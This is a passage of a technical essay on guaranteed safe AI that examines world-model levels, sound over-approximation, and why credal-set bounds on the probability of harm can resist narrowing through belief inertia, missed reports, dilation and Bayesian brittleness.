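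An attacker can always guess a secret key by luck, so the probability of a break is never quite zero. In a symbolic proof, cryptographers assume the attacker can do anything except guess keys or break the underlying ciphers, so the probability can again be zero. A computational proof allows guessing and bounds its probability. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs of both kinds. The computational kind doesn't specify the attacker's strategy but uses a known probability for the key, and this combination also works outside cryptography.

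### Harm through people and cells

Processor designers rule out nearly all the transitions that silicon might make and document the rest. Nobody has done this for people or living cells, so a model that does not constrain their behaviour almost always contains a path to harm.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone directions to the station. If the world model allows the reader to do anything, one possibility is that the reader follows the directions and attacks a stranger there. Dalrymple's example specification ignores harm that would have happened anyway, but it still counts this attack, because the model allows a reader who would have stayed at home without the directions. The same argument applies to any output, so only a chatbot that outputs nothing passes.

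Biology has a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. If the model leaves enough of those facts open, it allows for some version of the cell that the molecule would kill.

### The scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

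| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to specific human-made models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
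| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the limiting case. Like Level 0, it has no world model, but a Level 0 system relies on unwritten assumptions, whereas a Level 5 guarantee relies on no assumptions about the world. By the collapse proof, such a guarantee exists only for properties that hold in every possible world. For example, one can prove at Level 5 that a sorting algorithm, as a piece of mathematics, returns its input in ascending order, but one can't prove of any output that it leaves people unharmed, because in some possible world it doesn't.

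So for most harms people care about, the top level of the scale offers the most safety but no information. The scale ranks levels only by safety, so a higher level is not always a better target. Even the library proofs fall short of Level 5, because they assume a particular kind of processor and operating system, though they cover every input below the size limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high, because a handwritten model contains the engineer's assumptions, which rules out Level 5, and Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to physics.

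Level 4 is based on *sound abstraction*. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that can match every change in the detailed one. The paper's definition includes probabilities, but the version without them is easier to follow. If an abstract state $a$ describes a detailed state $x$, and $x$ can change into $x'$, then $a$ must be able to change into some abstract state that describes $x'$. Suppose that any abstract state describing a harmful situation is labeled "harmful".

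The first state of any real path to harm has an abstract description, and the definition guarantees a matching abstract state for each later step. The last abstract state carries the harm label. Every real path to harm therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if a search of that model finds no path to harm, there is none in reality.

The converse fails. If a coarse model of the hospital treats both sides of the rail as one state called "near the stairs", it contains a path down the stairs that the real robot can't take. The bound is then 1 even though the true answer is 0.

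A proof at Level 4 would also need limits on where it applies. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physical theories completely accurate in certain domains, and suggest that the specification require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the computation to be immense and propose building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as particles.

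### An unpredictable person and a sensor

One world model can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an engineer might model the sensors at Level 5 and use a weaker level for the social domain, where that much rigour is out of reach. But assuming nothing about people is easy. Getting a useful bound afterwards is harder, and it often helps to do the reverse, leaving the person's behaviour open and assigning probabilities to the sensor's.

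Their proposal to model people by nondeterminism makes this possible. They remark that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Nondeterminism requires only a class of permitted behaviours, some of them perhaps random, and that class can be wide enough to include any behaviour.

Suppose the hospital robot stops whenever its sensor detects someone in the way. It can hit a person only if the sensor has failed *and* the person steps in front of it. On any given trip the sensor fails with probability 0.001, whatever the person does. Let $F$ be the event that the sensor fails and $B$ the event that the person steps out. Then

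$$P(\text{harm})=P(F)\,P(B\mid F)\le 0.001\times 1=0.001.$$

The bound is exact because the class of behaviours includes a person who always steps out, and the lower probability is 0 because the class also includes a person who never does. The calculation doesn't assume that the person is careful, predictable or independent of the sensor. Even if the person knows that the sensor has failed and steps out for that reason, the bound for the trip is still 0.001.

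It does require that the person has no influence on the sensor. A visitor who hangs a coat over it makes the failure certain, and if the model allows for such visitors the bound is 1 again. Here is how the bound depends on what the engineers assume:

| Person | Sensor | Upper probability of harm on one trip |
|---|---|---|
| May do anything | May fail at any time | 1 |
| May do anything, including disabling the sensor | Fails with probability 0.001 if left alone | 1 |
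| May do anything except affect the sensor | Fails with probability 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Steps out with probability at most 0.1, even when the sensor has failed | Fails with probability 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Adding a model of the person, as in the last row, lowers the bound by a factor of ten, but the engineers then have to defend a claim about how people behave around a faulty robot. If the threshold for a trip is 0.01, they don't need that claim. They would do better to work on the failure rate and on making the sensor hard to cover.

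For other harms, the order of events also matters. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pass on the left or the right, and harm occurs if the person is standing on the same side. The upper probability of harm is 1 if the person can see the result before moving, and 0.5 if they must choose a side beforehand, whichever side they choose. This is a version of Liell-Cock and Staton's coin and switch, where the standard method's vacuous answer corresponds to someone setting the switch after seeing the coin. The order makes no difference in the sensor example, because stepping out is the worst choice whether or not the sensor has failed.

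A model can leave much uncertain and still give a useful bound if every path to harm passes through some event whose probability people know and nobody can manipulate. Designers of engineered systems can sometimes add such an event, but it is much harder to find one between a chatbot's answer and what a reader does with it.

### The argument over world models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that world models can be relied on this heavily. Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, answers two of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One is Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs will "at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but no guarantee about the physical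 landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software. Dickson adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on its initial conditions as well as a model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why one would or wouldn't expect it to. He is especially scathing about a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks such proofs would take something like a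 thousand years of progress in microbiology, because people don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But the model only has to be a *sound over-approximation*, which means it must allow everything that can really happen and may allow more. For example, a model that places a machine's temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. The model can also leave unknown initial conditions open.

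For DNA, Ammann proposes a much narrower check than simulating the whole body. To guarantee that a virus will not infect a human, the check would pair every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone.

The reply is logically valid, by the same argument as for sound abstractions. If the model includes every real path and contains no harmful path, then no real path is harmful. Dickson is right that the model is simplified, but a simplification that only adds possibilities can't make the bound false.

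Hatfield-Dodds's objection is harder to answer, because somebody has to show that the model includes every path. The virus check is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete, including variants that few people carry, and if the model of each pair never misses a way for the virus to enter. Even then, it covers only infection of humans by the virus as written, so a virus that kills crops would pass. The problem has moved, as Hatfield-Dodds says, but it is also smaller, because these are far smaller claims than "this sequence is safe" and biologists could test some of them one at a time.

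Another of Ammann's examples doesn't support the case for soundness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that it had no certified error bound, so nobody knows whether it covers everything the rubber can do. Ammann would rely on run-time monitoring to detect any difference between the real rubber and the simulation.

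Even a model that everyone accepts as sound may be of little use. Suppose a laboratory submits 1,000 sequences, of which 10 are dangerous. One sound model rejects those 10 and 40 harmless ones. A cruder model that rejects all 1,000 is just as sound. Each model "soundly over-approximates reality", so a buyer can't choose between them on that basis.

How much the over-approximation matters also depends on the question. If a machine fails at 60 degrees, the guarantee that it stays below 50 shows that it won't fail. If it fails at 45, the same guarantee can't rule out failure, even if the real temperature never goes above 30. One can't work out in general how much information an over-approximation loses, so somebody has to run it on cases already known to be safe and count how many it rejects.

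Ammann acknowledges that the approach's drawbacks are too great for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits well-understood, predictable areas of the kind Dalrymple's thesis called for, such as supply chains, and Ammann thinks there are more of these than people expect. So Ammann and Dickson largely agree about chatbots, but they disagree about cases like the virus check, where the science is partial and no one has yet measured how much a sound model would reject.

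Ammann says the virus check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that testing for binding to human proteins is too broad because many useful drugs bind to them too. The suggested remedy is to develop antibodies against each flagged protein and refuse synthesis only where no antibody works. That would let more sequences through, but the certificate would then show that doctors have a countermeasure, which is weaker than showing that the virus can't infect anyone.

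The usual remedy for a false alarm in model checking is to look at the counterexample, show that the real system can't follow that path, and remove that path from the model. This would work for the robot and the rail, but not for a gene therapy, because the therapy does enter human cells. To approve it, the certifier would need to know what it does inside them, and the narrow check was attractive because it avoided that question.

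## Why more data may not narrow the bound

A hospital that doesn't know how often its delivery robot causes harm can run the robot and count how often it does. With many credal sets, the upper probability of harm falls with every harmless delivery, but with others it is still one after a million of them. Sometimes an observation widens the interval between the lower and upper probabilities whatever the result.

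### Updating every member

For a single distribution $P$, Bayes' rule replaces the probability of harm $P(H)$ with $P(H\mid E)=P(H\cap E)/P(E)$ once somebody has observed $E$. For a credal set, the usual method applies the rule to each member separately and takes the extremes of the results:

$$\overline{P}(H\mid E)=\sup_{P\in K,\;P(E)>0}\frac{P(H\cap E)}{P(E)},$$

with the infimum for the lower probability. This is the *generalized Bayes rule*, and Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, count it among the most widely used rules for sets. It's easy to miss how little it removes. A distribution that gave $E$ a probability of one in a billion stays in the set and counts as much as one that gave it 0.9. Only members that gave $E$ a probability of zero drop out.

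Suppose the robot harms someone on each delivery with a constant but unknown probability $\theta$, the harm rate, and deliveries are independent given $\theta$. Engineers can describe their uncertainty about $\theta$ with a *prior*, a distribution over possible rates. Each prior implies a distribution over sequences of deliveries, so a set of priors is a credal set. A common family is Beta$(a,b)$, which has an expected rate of $a/(a+b)$ and becomes Beta$(a,b+n)$ after $n$ harmless deliveries. The expected rate, which is also the probability of harm on the next delivery, is then

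$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

If the set contains only the priors Beta(1, 9) and Beta(1, 99), the upper probability of harm starts at 0.1. After 1,000 harmless deliveries, the two priors give probabilities of 0.00099 and 0.00091, so the bound has fallen a hundredfold and the two probabilities are nearly equal.

### Inertia

Now let the set contain every Beta prior, with any positive $a$ and $b$. For every $n$,

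$$\sup_{a,b>0}\frac{a}{a+b+n}=1,$$

because one can hold $b$ fixed and make $a$ as large as one likes. Setting $a=99(b+n)$ gives an expected rate of exactly 0.99. After a million harmless deliveries, with $b=1$, that takes an $a$ of about 99 million, and the set contains that prior. The lower probability is 0, since $a$ can also be close to zero. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the test.

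Under each of these priors, the expected rate tends to 0 as $n$ grows. But it can fall arbitrarily slowly depending on the prior, so no number of deliveries is enough to make it small under all of them at once. The prior that keeps the bound at 0.99 also fits the record very poorly, since it assigned $n$ harmless deliveries a probability below $100^{-n}$.

Fixing $a+b=s$ removes the problem, because the upper probability is then $s/(s+n)$, or about 0.002 for $s=2$ and $n=1{,}000$.

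When $a+b$ is large, a Beta prior can concentrate around any rate from 0 to 1, so the full Beta set includes priors that are nearly certain of each rate and therefore represents complete ignorance about it. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports that Walley proved in his 1991 book that priors this imprecise stay just as imprecise after updating, whatever the type and amount of data. Gong and Meng prove a version for any event $H$ whose probability ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, provided every distribution in the set gives the evidence a probability above some positive floor. If a distribution gives $H$ a probability of 1, no evidence it allows for can lower that probability. If the set only contains distributions that come arbitrarily close to 1, the floor ensures that their updated probabilities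 also come arbitrarily close to 1.

Walley's solution was *near-ignorance*. A near-ignorance set gives the whole interval from 0 to 1 for some questions, such as whether the next delivery causes harm, but not for all. The set with $a+b=s$ is an example, and its version for more than two outcomes is the imprecise Dirichlet model. Piatti and colleagues give two principles in favour of near-ignorance. *Symmetry* requires someone who knows nothing to favour no outcome over another. *Embedding* requires an event's probability not to depend on how one divides up the alternatives. A uniform distribution violates embedding, since it gives serious harm a probability of 1/2 on the list "serious harm, no serious harm" and 1/3 on the list "serious, minor, none". For the next outcome, only the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies both principles.

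The near-ignorant set makes a hidden assumption by leaving out every prior that is confident of a middling rate. If every prior were allowed, the upper probability that the first two deliveries have different results would be 0.5, as with the coin of unknown bias. With $a+b=s$ it is $s/(2(s+1))$, which is 1/3 for $s=2$. The set still contains priors with nearly all their weight close to a rate of 1, but a rate of exactly 1 makes a harmless delivery impossible, so a single harmless delivery moves much of their weight to lower rates. For $s=2$, this cuts the bound from 1 to 2/3.

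Philosophers call this failure to respond to data *belief inertia*, and *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists it as one of two famous problems with credal sets. James Joyce (2010), Aron Vallinder (2018) and Sarah Moss have also written about it. Under every prior in the Beta set, a harmless delivery is evidence for a lower rate. This weakens the defence that inertia is the right result for somebody who knows nothing, which relies on the idea that learning requires some prior view about what the data would show. For a certificate, it seems better to exclude in advance the priors that respond least to data, provided the certifier states this as an assumption that others can challenge. The drawback is that people choose wide sets to avoid excluding things before they have evidence.

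### Harm reports that can miss a harm

Near-ignorance rescues the bound only if the hospital sees every outcome correctly. In practice it sees incident reports, and some harms go unreported.

Piatti and colleagues study this case. Each trial has a true outcome that nobody observes and a signal that somebody does, such as a patient's illness and a medical test. They assume that the probabilities of each signal given each outcome are known, and that a signal depends only on the outcome of its own trial. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest. Their theorem says that the upper expectation of $f$ stays at its maximum after the data if three conditions hold:

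1. Before the data, the upper expectation of $f$ over the set of priors equals the maximum of $f$.
2. The observed data have a strictly positive probability at every $\theta$ where $f$ reaches that maximum.
3. That probability varies continuously with $\theta$ near those points.

The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum. If the data have positive probability at every $\theta$, an interval that was vacuous at both ends stays vacuous.

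For the robot, $f$ is the harm rate, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a harm goes unreported with probability $\epsilon$ and there are no false reports. If the rate were 1, the robot would harm someone on every delivery, and the hospital would see $n$ clean reports in a row with probability $\epsilon^n$. This probability is tiny but positive, so all three conditions hold and the bound stays at 1.

A simplified prior shows the mechanism. Put weight $\eta$ on a rate of 0 and the rest on a rate of 1. After $n$ clean reports, the weight on a rate of 1 is

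$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\epsilon^n}{(1-\eta)\,\epsilon^n+\eta}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, a prior with $\eta=10^{-9}$ still puts a weight of 0.999 on a rate of 1 after three clean reports. More reports would overcome this prior, but the set contains priors with an even smaller $\eta$. If $\epsilon$ is exactly zero, the first clean report rules out a rate of 1 under all of these priors.

The size of $\epsilon$ makes no difference as long as it is positive. After 1,000 clean reports, allowing for 1 per cent of harms being missed, rather than none, raises the expected rate only slightly under a single uniform prior, from 0.000998 to about 0.001008, but it raises the upper probability from 0.002 to 1 under the near-ignorant set with $s=2$.

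For the near-ignorant set with fixed $s$, Piatti and colleagues show that the upper probability of harm falls below 1 if and only if at least one observed signal would have been impossible had harm occurred. So false alarms don't matter for this bound, but missed harms do. (The lower probability rises above 0 only if at least one observed signal would have been impossible *without* harm.) Oddly, one infallible inspection can be enough. Suppose inspectors who never miss a harm check one of the 1,000 deliveries and find no harm, and the other 999 have clean reports that miss 1 per cent of harms. For $s=2$ the bound is then about 0.002, because the inspection stops the extreme priors from keeping the bound at 1, and the ordinary reports can then lower it. If the inspectors could miss even one harm in a billion, the bound would still be 1.

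A monitor that outputs a suspicion score has the same problem. If the score has bell-shaped noise, every score is possible whether or not harm occurred, so the theorem applies.

Piatti and colleagues considered ways around the result and rejected them. One is to predict the next report instead of the next harm, but if the model includes the error rates, that interval also stays as wide as they allow. Another is to estimate the rate of reports as though any rate were possible, and correct for errors afterwards. Suppose 10 per cent of harms go unreported and 5 per cent of harmless deliveries produce a false report. After 1,000 clean reports, the upper probability of a report is about 0.002, and correcting for errors turns this into an impossible harm probability of about −0.056. Practitioners usually treat the reports as the truth. This has given useful results in several applications, and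 Piatti and colleagues call the conflict with their theorem an open problem.

### Dilation

In the cases so far, the data left the bound where it was. They can also make it worse. Let $A$ be a toss of a fair coin and $B$ an independent toss of a coin with unknown bias $q$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Somebody sees both and announces only that they agree. The probability of agreement is $\tfrac12$ for every $q$, as with the coin and the switch of unknown position. The probability that both are heads is $\tfrac12 q$. So

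$$P(A\text{ heads}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12}=q,$$

and $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Before the announcement, the probability of heads on $A$ was exactly 0.5. Had the announcement been that the tosses differ, the probability would have been $1-q$, which has the same range. Either way, the interval expands from a single number to everything.

*Dilation* occurs when the interval for an event becomes wider for every possible result of an observation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated when this happens in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that some robust Bayesian models still dilate in the large-sample limit.

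A certificate can dilate too. Say the hospital robot's sensor has failed with probability 0.001, and a diagnostic light of unknown quality is on with probability $q$, independently of the sensor. A technician reports only that the light is "right", meaning on with a failed sensor or off with a working one. The probability of a failed sensor is now

$$\frac{0.001\,q}{0.001\,q+0.999\,(1-q)},$$

which runs from 0 to 1 as $q$ does. If the technician reports that the light is "wrong", the range is the same. A robot that met a threshold of 0.01 before the report fails after either version of it. This gives the developer a reason to keep the technician away from the light.

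The apparent paradox comes from combining two worst cases. The probability of heads on $A$ is highest at $q=1$ when the tosses agree and at $q=0$ when they differ. No single coin has both biases, and for any actual $q$ the two probabilities average to 0.5. Gong and Meng find the same mistake in a related puzzle, where the possible pairs of answers lie on a curve but people reason as if they filled a square. This is the same rectangle as in robust decision processes, and here it allows $q$ to take a different value after each announcement. If the hospital decides in advance to run the robot whatever the technician reports, the probability that it runs with a failed sensor is 0.001 for every $q$, and a certificate for that plan remains valid. The dilated figure matters when the hospital wants to decide after the report.

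Not every unvalidated signal can cause dilation. As Gong and Meng report, Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires the set to include a distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. In the coin example, this is the distribution with $q=\tfrac12$. If a clean report is evidence against harm under every distribution in the set, it can't dilate the probability of harm. So engineers can prevent dilation by establishing whether a signal raises or lowers the probability of harm, even if they can't establish by how much.

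### Brittleness

The Beta set was extremely wide from the start. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that sets with more structure often behave no better when the data are continuous measurements.

Suppose the load on a robot's wheel lies between 0 and 1, and a load above 0.75 is harmful. Its engineers don't know the distribution of loads, so they need a prior over distributions. They specify only that the mean load, averaged over this prior, is 0.375. Before any measurement, the upper probability of a harmful load is $0.375/0.75=0.5$. Owhadi and colleagues prove that after $n$ sufficiently precise measurements, this upper probability is 1, for any $n$ and wherever the measurements fell.

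The prior responsible for this puts nearly all its weight on distributions that look harmless, but each of these gives zero probability to a tiny interval around one of the measured values. It puts the rest on distributions in which almost every load is harmful and the measured values have a small but nonzero probability. Updating on the data with Bayes' rule eliminates the harmless-looking distributions and moves all the weight to the harmful ones.

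The general theorem covers any quantity of interest and any finite list of fixed features. It has two conditions, which Owhadi and colleagues consider very weak. First, for almost every combination of feature values, some distribution with those values must give almost no probability to a small interval around one of the data points. Second, with positive probability, there must be a distribution that nearly maximizes the quantity while giving every such interval some probability. If both conditions hold, the upper bound after the data is the highest value that any distribution in the model allows. A parallel result gives the lower bound.

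Another of their theorems covers every model within a small distance of an ordinary statistical model. However small that distance is, the bounds after sufficiently precise data cover at least the whole range of values in the original model. The longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), illustrates this with two almost identical models that differ in a narrow gap around a single observation at 0.5. One model gives an expected mean of 0.5 and the other a value close to 1.

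Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute their relevance. Wallstrom and Higdon, in *Is Bayesian inference “brittle”?*, object that the extreme models depend on the observed data, since nobody would choose a prior with a gap at 0.5 before seeing a measurement of 0.5. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the set of priors is fixed in advance, and the data only determine which member is worst. This is true of any worst case over a set of priors, so the objection would rule out ever checking conclusions against such a set. The reply seems right, but the engineers can still exclude all priors with such gaps if they have a reason to believe that loads vary smoothly.

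The statistician Christian Hennig suggested something like this in a comment on a later post by Owhadi and Scovel (2015), also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, asking whether requiring smooth or single-peaked densities would prevent the sudden drops around the data. Owhadi and Scovel's answer concerned a different notion of robustness, so it didn't settle the question.

Michael Evans raises three objections in his review of the companion paper *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013). He argues that real measurements have finite precision, so real statistical problems are finite and continuous distributions only approximate them. He also suggests that the set of priors may be too large, which would make a wide range unsurprising. Finally, he says the theorems concern one way of estimating a quantity, the average after updating, and that other ways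 are more robust.

The point about precision has some support in the theorems themselves. The companion paper studies the mean of an unknown distribution on $[0,1]$ when the prior fixes the distribution of the first $k$ moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on). For one data point measured to within $\delta$, the upper bound on the mean after the data is at least

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}.$$

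With $k=1$ and a precision of one in a million, this is about 0.90, up from 0.5 before the data. With $k=10$, the formula guarantees 0.90 only for measurements finer than about $10^{-43}$, which no instrument can make. Owhadi and Scovel agree that coarse enough measurements restore robustness, though they also limit how closely the estimate can approach the truth. But Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered the challenge unanswered.

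Having a finite number of possible outcomes protects against brittleness but not inertia. A delivery has only two possible outcomes, harm or no harm, but if we start with the set of all Beta priors, observing a million deliveries still doesn't change the bound on the probability of harm.

### Dropping priors that predicted badly

In the Beta example, the priors that kept the bound high had given the record an absurdly low probability. An obvious repair is to discard such priors. (The set of plausible theories that Yoshua Bengio and others use to bound harm has a similar motivation.) Say the certifier keeps a prior only if it gave the $n$ harmless deliveries a probability of at least $c$. The upper probability of harm on the next delivery is then

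$$1-c^{1/n}.$$

The expected rate is highest when the prior is concentrated on the one rate that gives the record a probability of exactly $c$, and spreading the prior out can't raise it. After 1,000 deliveries the bound is 0.0030 for $c=0.05$ and 0.0137 for $c=10^{-6}$, so the cut-off doesn't have to be severe to keep the bound low.

The bound can also allow for fallible reports. If a share $\epsilon$ of harms goes unreported and there are no false reports, the bound after $n$ clean reports is $(1-c^{1/n})/(1-\epsilon)$, as long as that is below 1. It behaves roughly as one would want, barely changing when 1 per cent of harms are missed and becoming ten times as high when 90 per cent are.

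But the bound can now be false by chance. If the true harm rate is 0.01, the robot completes 200 deliveries without harm about 13 per cent of the time. With $c=0.5$, the certifier would then discard the true rate and report a bound of about 0.0035. A smaller $c$ makes such mistakes rarer but raises the bound, and Bayes' rule does not determine which $c$ to use.

The repair does not help with the two tosses. Every $q$ gave "agree" a probability of exactly one half, so every prior predicted it equally well.

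For continuous data, Owhadi and colleagues tried a related restriction. They required every distribution of loads in the model to give the data nearly the same probability, within a factor $\alpha$ either way of a reference value. In the wheel example, the upper probability for very precise measurements becomes $1/(1+1/\alpha^2)$:

| Allowed factor $\alpha$ | Upper probability of a harmful load after the data |
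|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

At $\alpha=1$ the bound is stable because the data have no effect. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are in tension. If the factor applies to each data point separately, the bound approaches 1 exponentially fast as data accumulate. But this restricts the distributions of loads and doesn't discard a prior for predicting badly overall, so it doesn't fully test the repair.

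### Changing the updating rule

One can replace the generalized Bayes rule instead of discarding priors. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives. *Dempster's rule* divides the highest probability of "harm and evidence" by the highest probability of the evidence, even if these come from different distributions, to get the upper probability of harm. The *Geometric rule* does the same with the lowest probabilities to get the lower probability of harm. Neither rule gives a wider interval than the generalized Bayes rule.

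An old puzzle serves as a test of the rules. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one with parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Let $\delta$ be the probability of naming B in that case. Once the guard has named B, A's chance of parole is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

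| Rule | A's chance after the guard's answer | Can it narrow a vacuous interval? | Can it produce a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | No | No |
| Dempster's | exactly 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric | exactly 0 | No | Yes |

By symmetry, each rule gives the same result whether the guard names B or C, so under Dempster's rule A's chance of parole rises from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. Before the guard answers, A would sell for 0.40 a ticket that pays 1 if A is paroled, and afterwards A would buy it back for 0.45. A is certain to lose 0.05 on the two trades, which statisticians call a *sure loss*.

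The Geometric rule's result is worse for a safety certificate. If the event is harm instead of parole, the rule takes a harm with a known probability of 1/3 and gives it an upper probability of 0, whatever the guard answers. The true probabilities after the two answers must average to 1/3, so at least one of those bounds is false. Dempster's rule can make the same kind of error about A's death. It lowers the probability that A dies from 2/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard answers, although the true probabilities must average to 2/3.

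None of the three rules can both avoid sure loss and learn from complete ignorance. The rules can also disagree about whether an observation should widen or narrow an interval. Gong and Meng prove, for a broad class of credal sets, that if a yes-or-no observation dilates an event under the Geometric rule, it narrows the event's interval under Dempster's rule, and vice versa. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study rules that narrow the interval. But Gong and Meng point out that narrowing the interval whatever one observes is just as suspicious, because if every possible result would exclude the same values, it is unclear why one shouldn't exclude them before looking.

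*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* proposes confidences about confidences as another way to limit dilation, although the argument relies partly on a conjecture.

Sometimes a certifier doesn't need to narrow the wide interval. Prisoner A should swap fates with C if possible, because A's chance is at most 1/2 without the swap and C's is at least 1/2. All three rules give this answer. A comparison between two robots might be just as clear even if neither has an informative bound of its own.

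### Restricting the prior set

The remaining option is to start with fewer priors, by fixing $a+b=s$, requiring smooth densities, or fixing a few beliefs that an expert can defend, as in conservative Bayesian inference. One can also avoid priors and build the credal set directly from past data, as *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes for conformal prediction.

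For fallible reports, Piatti and colleagues suggest allowing only priors that stay some minimum distance from certainty. In their preliminary experiments, this restriction made learning possible. In the simplified example with rates of 0 and 1, a very small minimum is enough. If every prior must give a rate of 0 a weight of at least $10^{-6}$, and reports miss 1 per cent of harms, five clean reports bring the bound down to about 0.0001. With a minimum of $10^{-100}$, reaching the same bound takes 52 clean reports.

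The minimum is hard to justify. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes a weight of $10^{-100}$ from a weight of zero, yet without a minimum, more data never change the bound. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction is arbitrary, and suggest looking for principles, similar to symmetry and embedding, that would yield a suitably large set of priors.

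## What makes a credal set honest

Whether a certifier may restrict the priors without evidence for that particular restriction depends on what honesty requires. One serious answer concerns which distributions a credal set may leave out, and the other concerns how often a method of building such sets gives false reassurance.

### Two standards

The *evidential standard* sharpens the earlier definition of an honest credal set by requiring every excluded distribution to conflict with the evidence or with a stated assumption. Applying it depends on what counts as conflict. If engineers exclude only harm rates that would make a record of a thousand harmless deliveries impossible, they must keep a rate of 0.99, because only a rate of exactly 1 rules that record out. If they also exclude rates that would make the record very improbable, they again need a cut-off, which the evidence doesn't supply.

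The *coverage standard* applies to the procedure that turns data into upper probabilities. It requires that the procedure rarely give a low upper probability to something true. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, states the condition exactly and calls it *validity*. Let $\theta$ be the true state of the world, $Z$ the data, and $H$ a statement about $\theta$, such as "the sensor is faulty". Let $\overline{\Pi}_Z(H)$ be the upper probability that the procedure assigns to $H$ on the basis of the data. The procedure is valid if

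$$\sup_{\theta\in H}P_\theta\{\overline{\Pi}_Z(H)\le a\}\le a\quad\text{for every } a\in[0,1]\text{ and every } H.$$

Here $P_\theta$ gives the probability of the data when $\theta$ is the true state, and $\theta\in H$ means that $H$ is true. If harm is the true state, the chance of assigning it an upper probability of $a$ or less is at most $a$. A hospital that runs a valid test on 1,000 robots with faulty sensors should expect at most 10 of them to get an upper probability of 0.01 or less for a fault. Martin argues that the same $a$ should appear in both places because a probability of 0.1 should mean the same thing whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or the reliability of a method.

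Coverage justifies setting a cut-off. If a certifier discards every harm rate under which a clean record had a probability below 0.05, they will discard the true rate less than 5 per cent of the time.

But coverage limits the share of faulty robots that pass, not the share of passing robots that are faulty. If a supplier ships only faulty robots, every robot that passes is faulty. Coverage alone also allows certificates that have no evidence behind them. Suppose a certifier ignores the data and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting an upper probability of harm of 0.05 on a one and of 1 on anything else. A harmful robot gets the low figure only one time in twenty, so the coverage condition holds for harm. A developer who is allowed to roll twenty times gets at least one low figure with probability 0.64. The evidential standard forbids this, because a die roll gives no reason to exclude anything.

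### Does ignorance require the vacuous set?

In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the best-known case for the evidential standard, James Joyce argues that a single distribution usually expresses more than the evidence supports. Suppose someone knows only that a coin's bias is somewhere between 0 and 1. Treating every bias as equally likely, though it looks modest, implies that the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. An engineer who knew nothing about a new robot and used the same prior would assign equally exact probabilities to the number of harms in its first 100 deliveries.

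Martin makes a similar point with a die. Someone who is sure that a die is fair gives each face a probability of 1/6. It seems wrong for someone who has no idea how the die is weighted or numbered to report the same figure. If the second person's set contains every possible die, the probability of each face ranges from 0 to 1.

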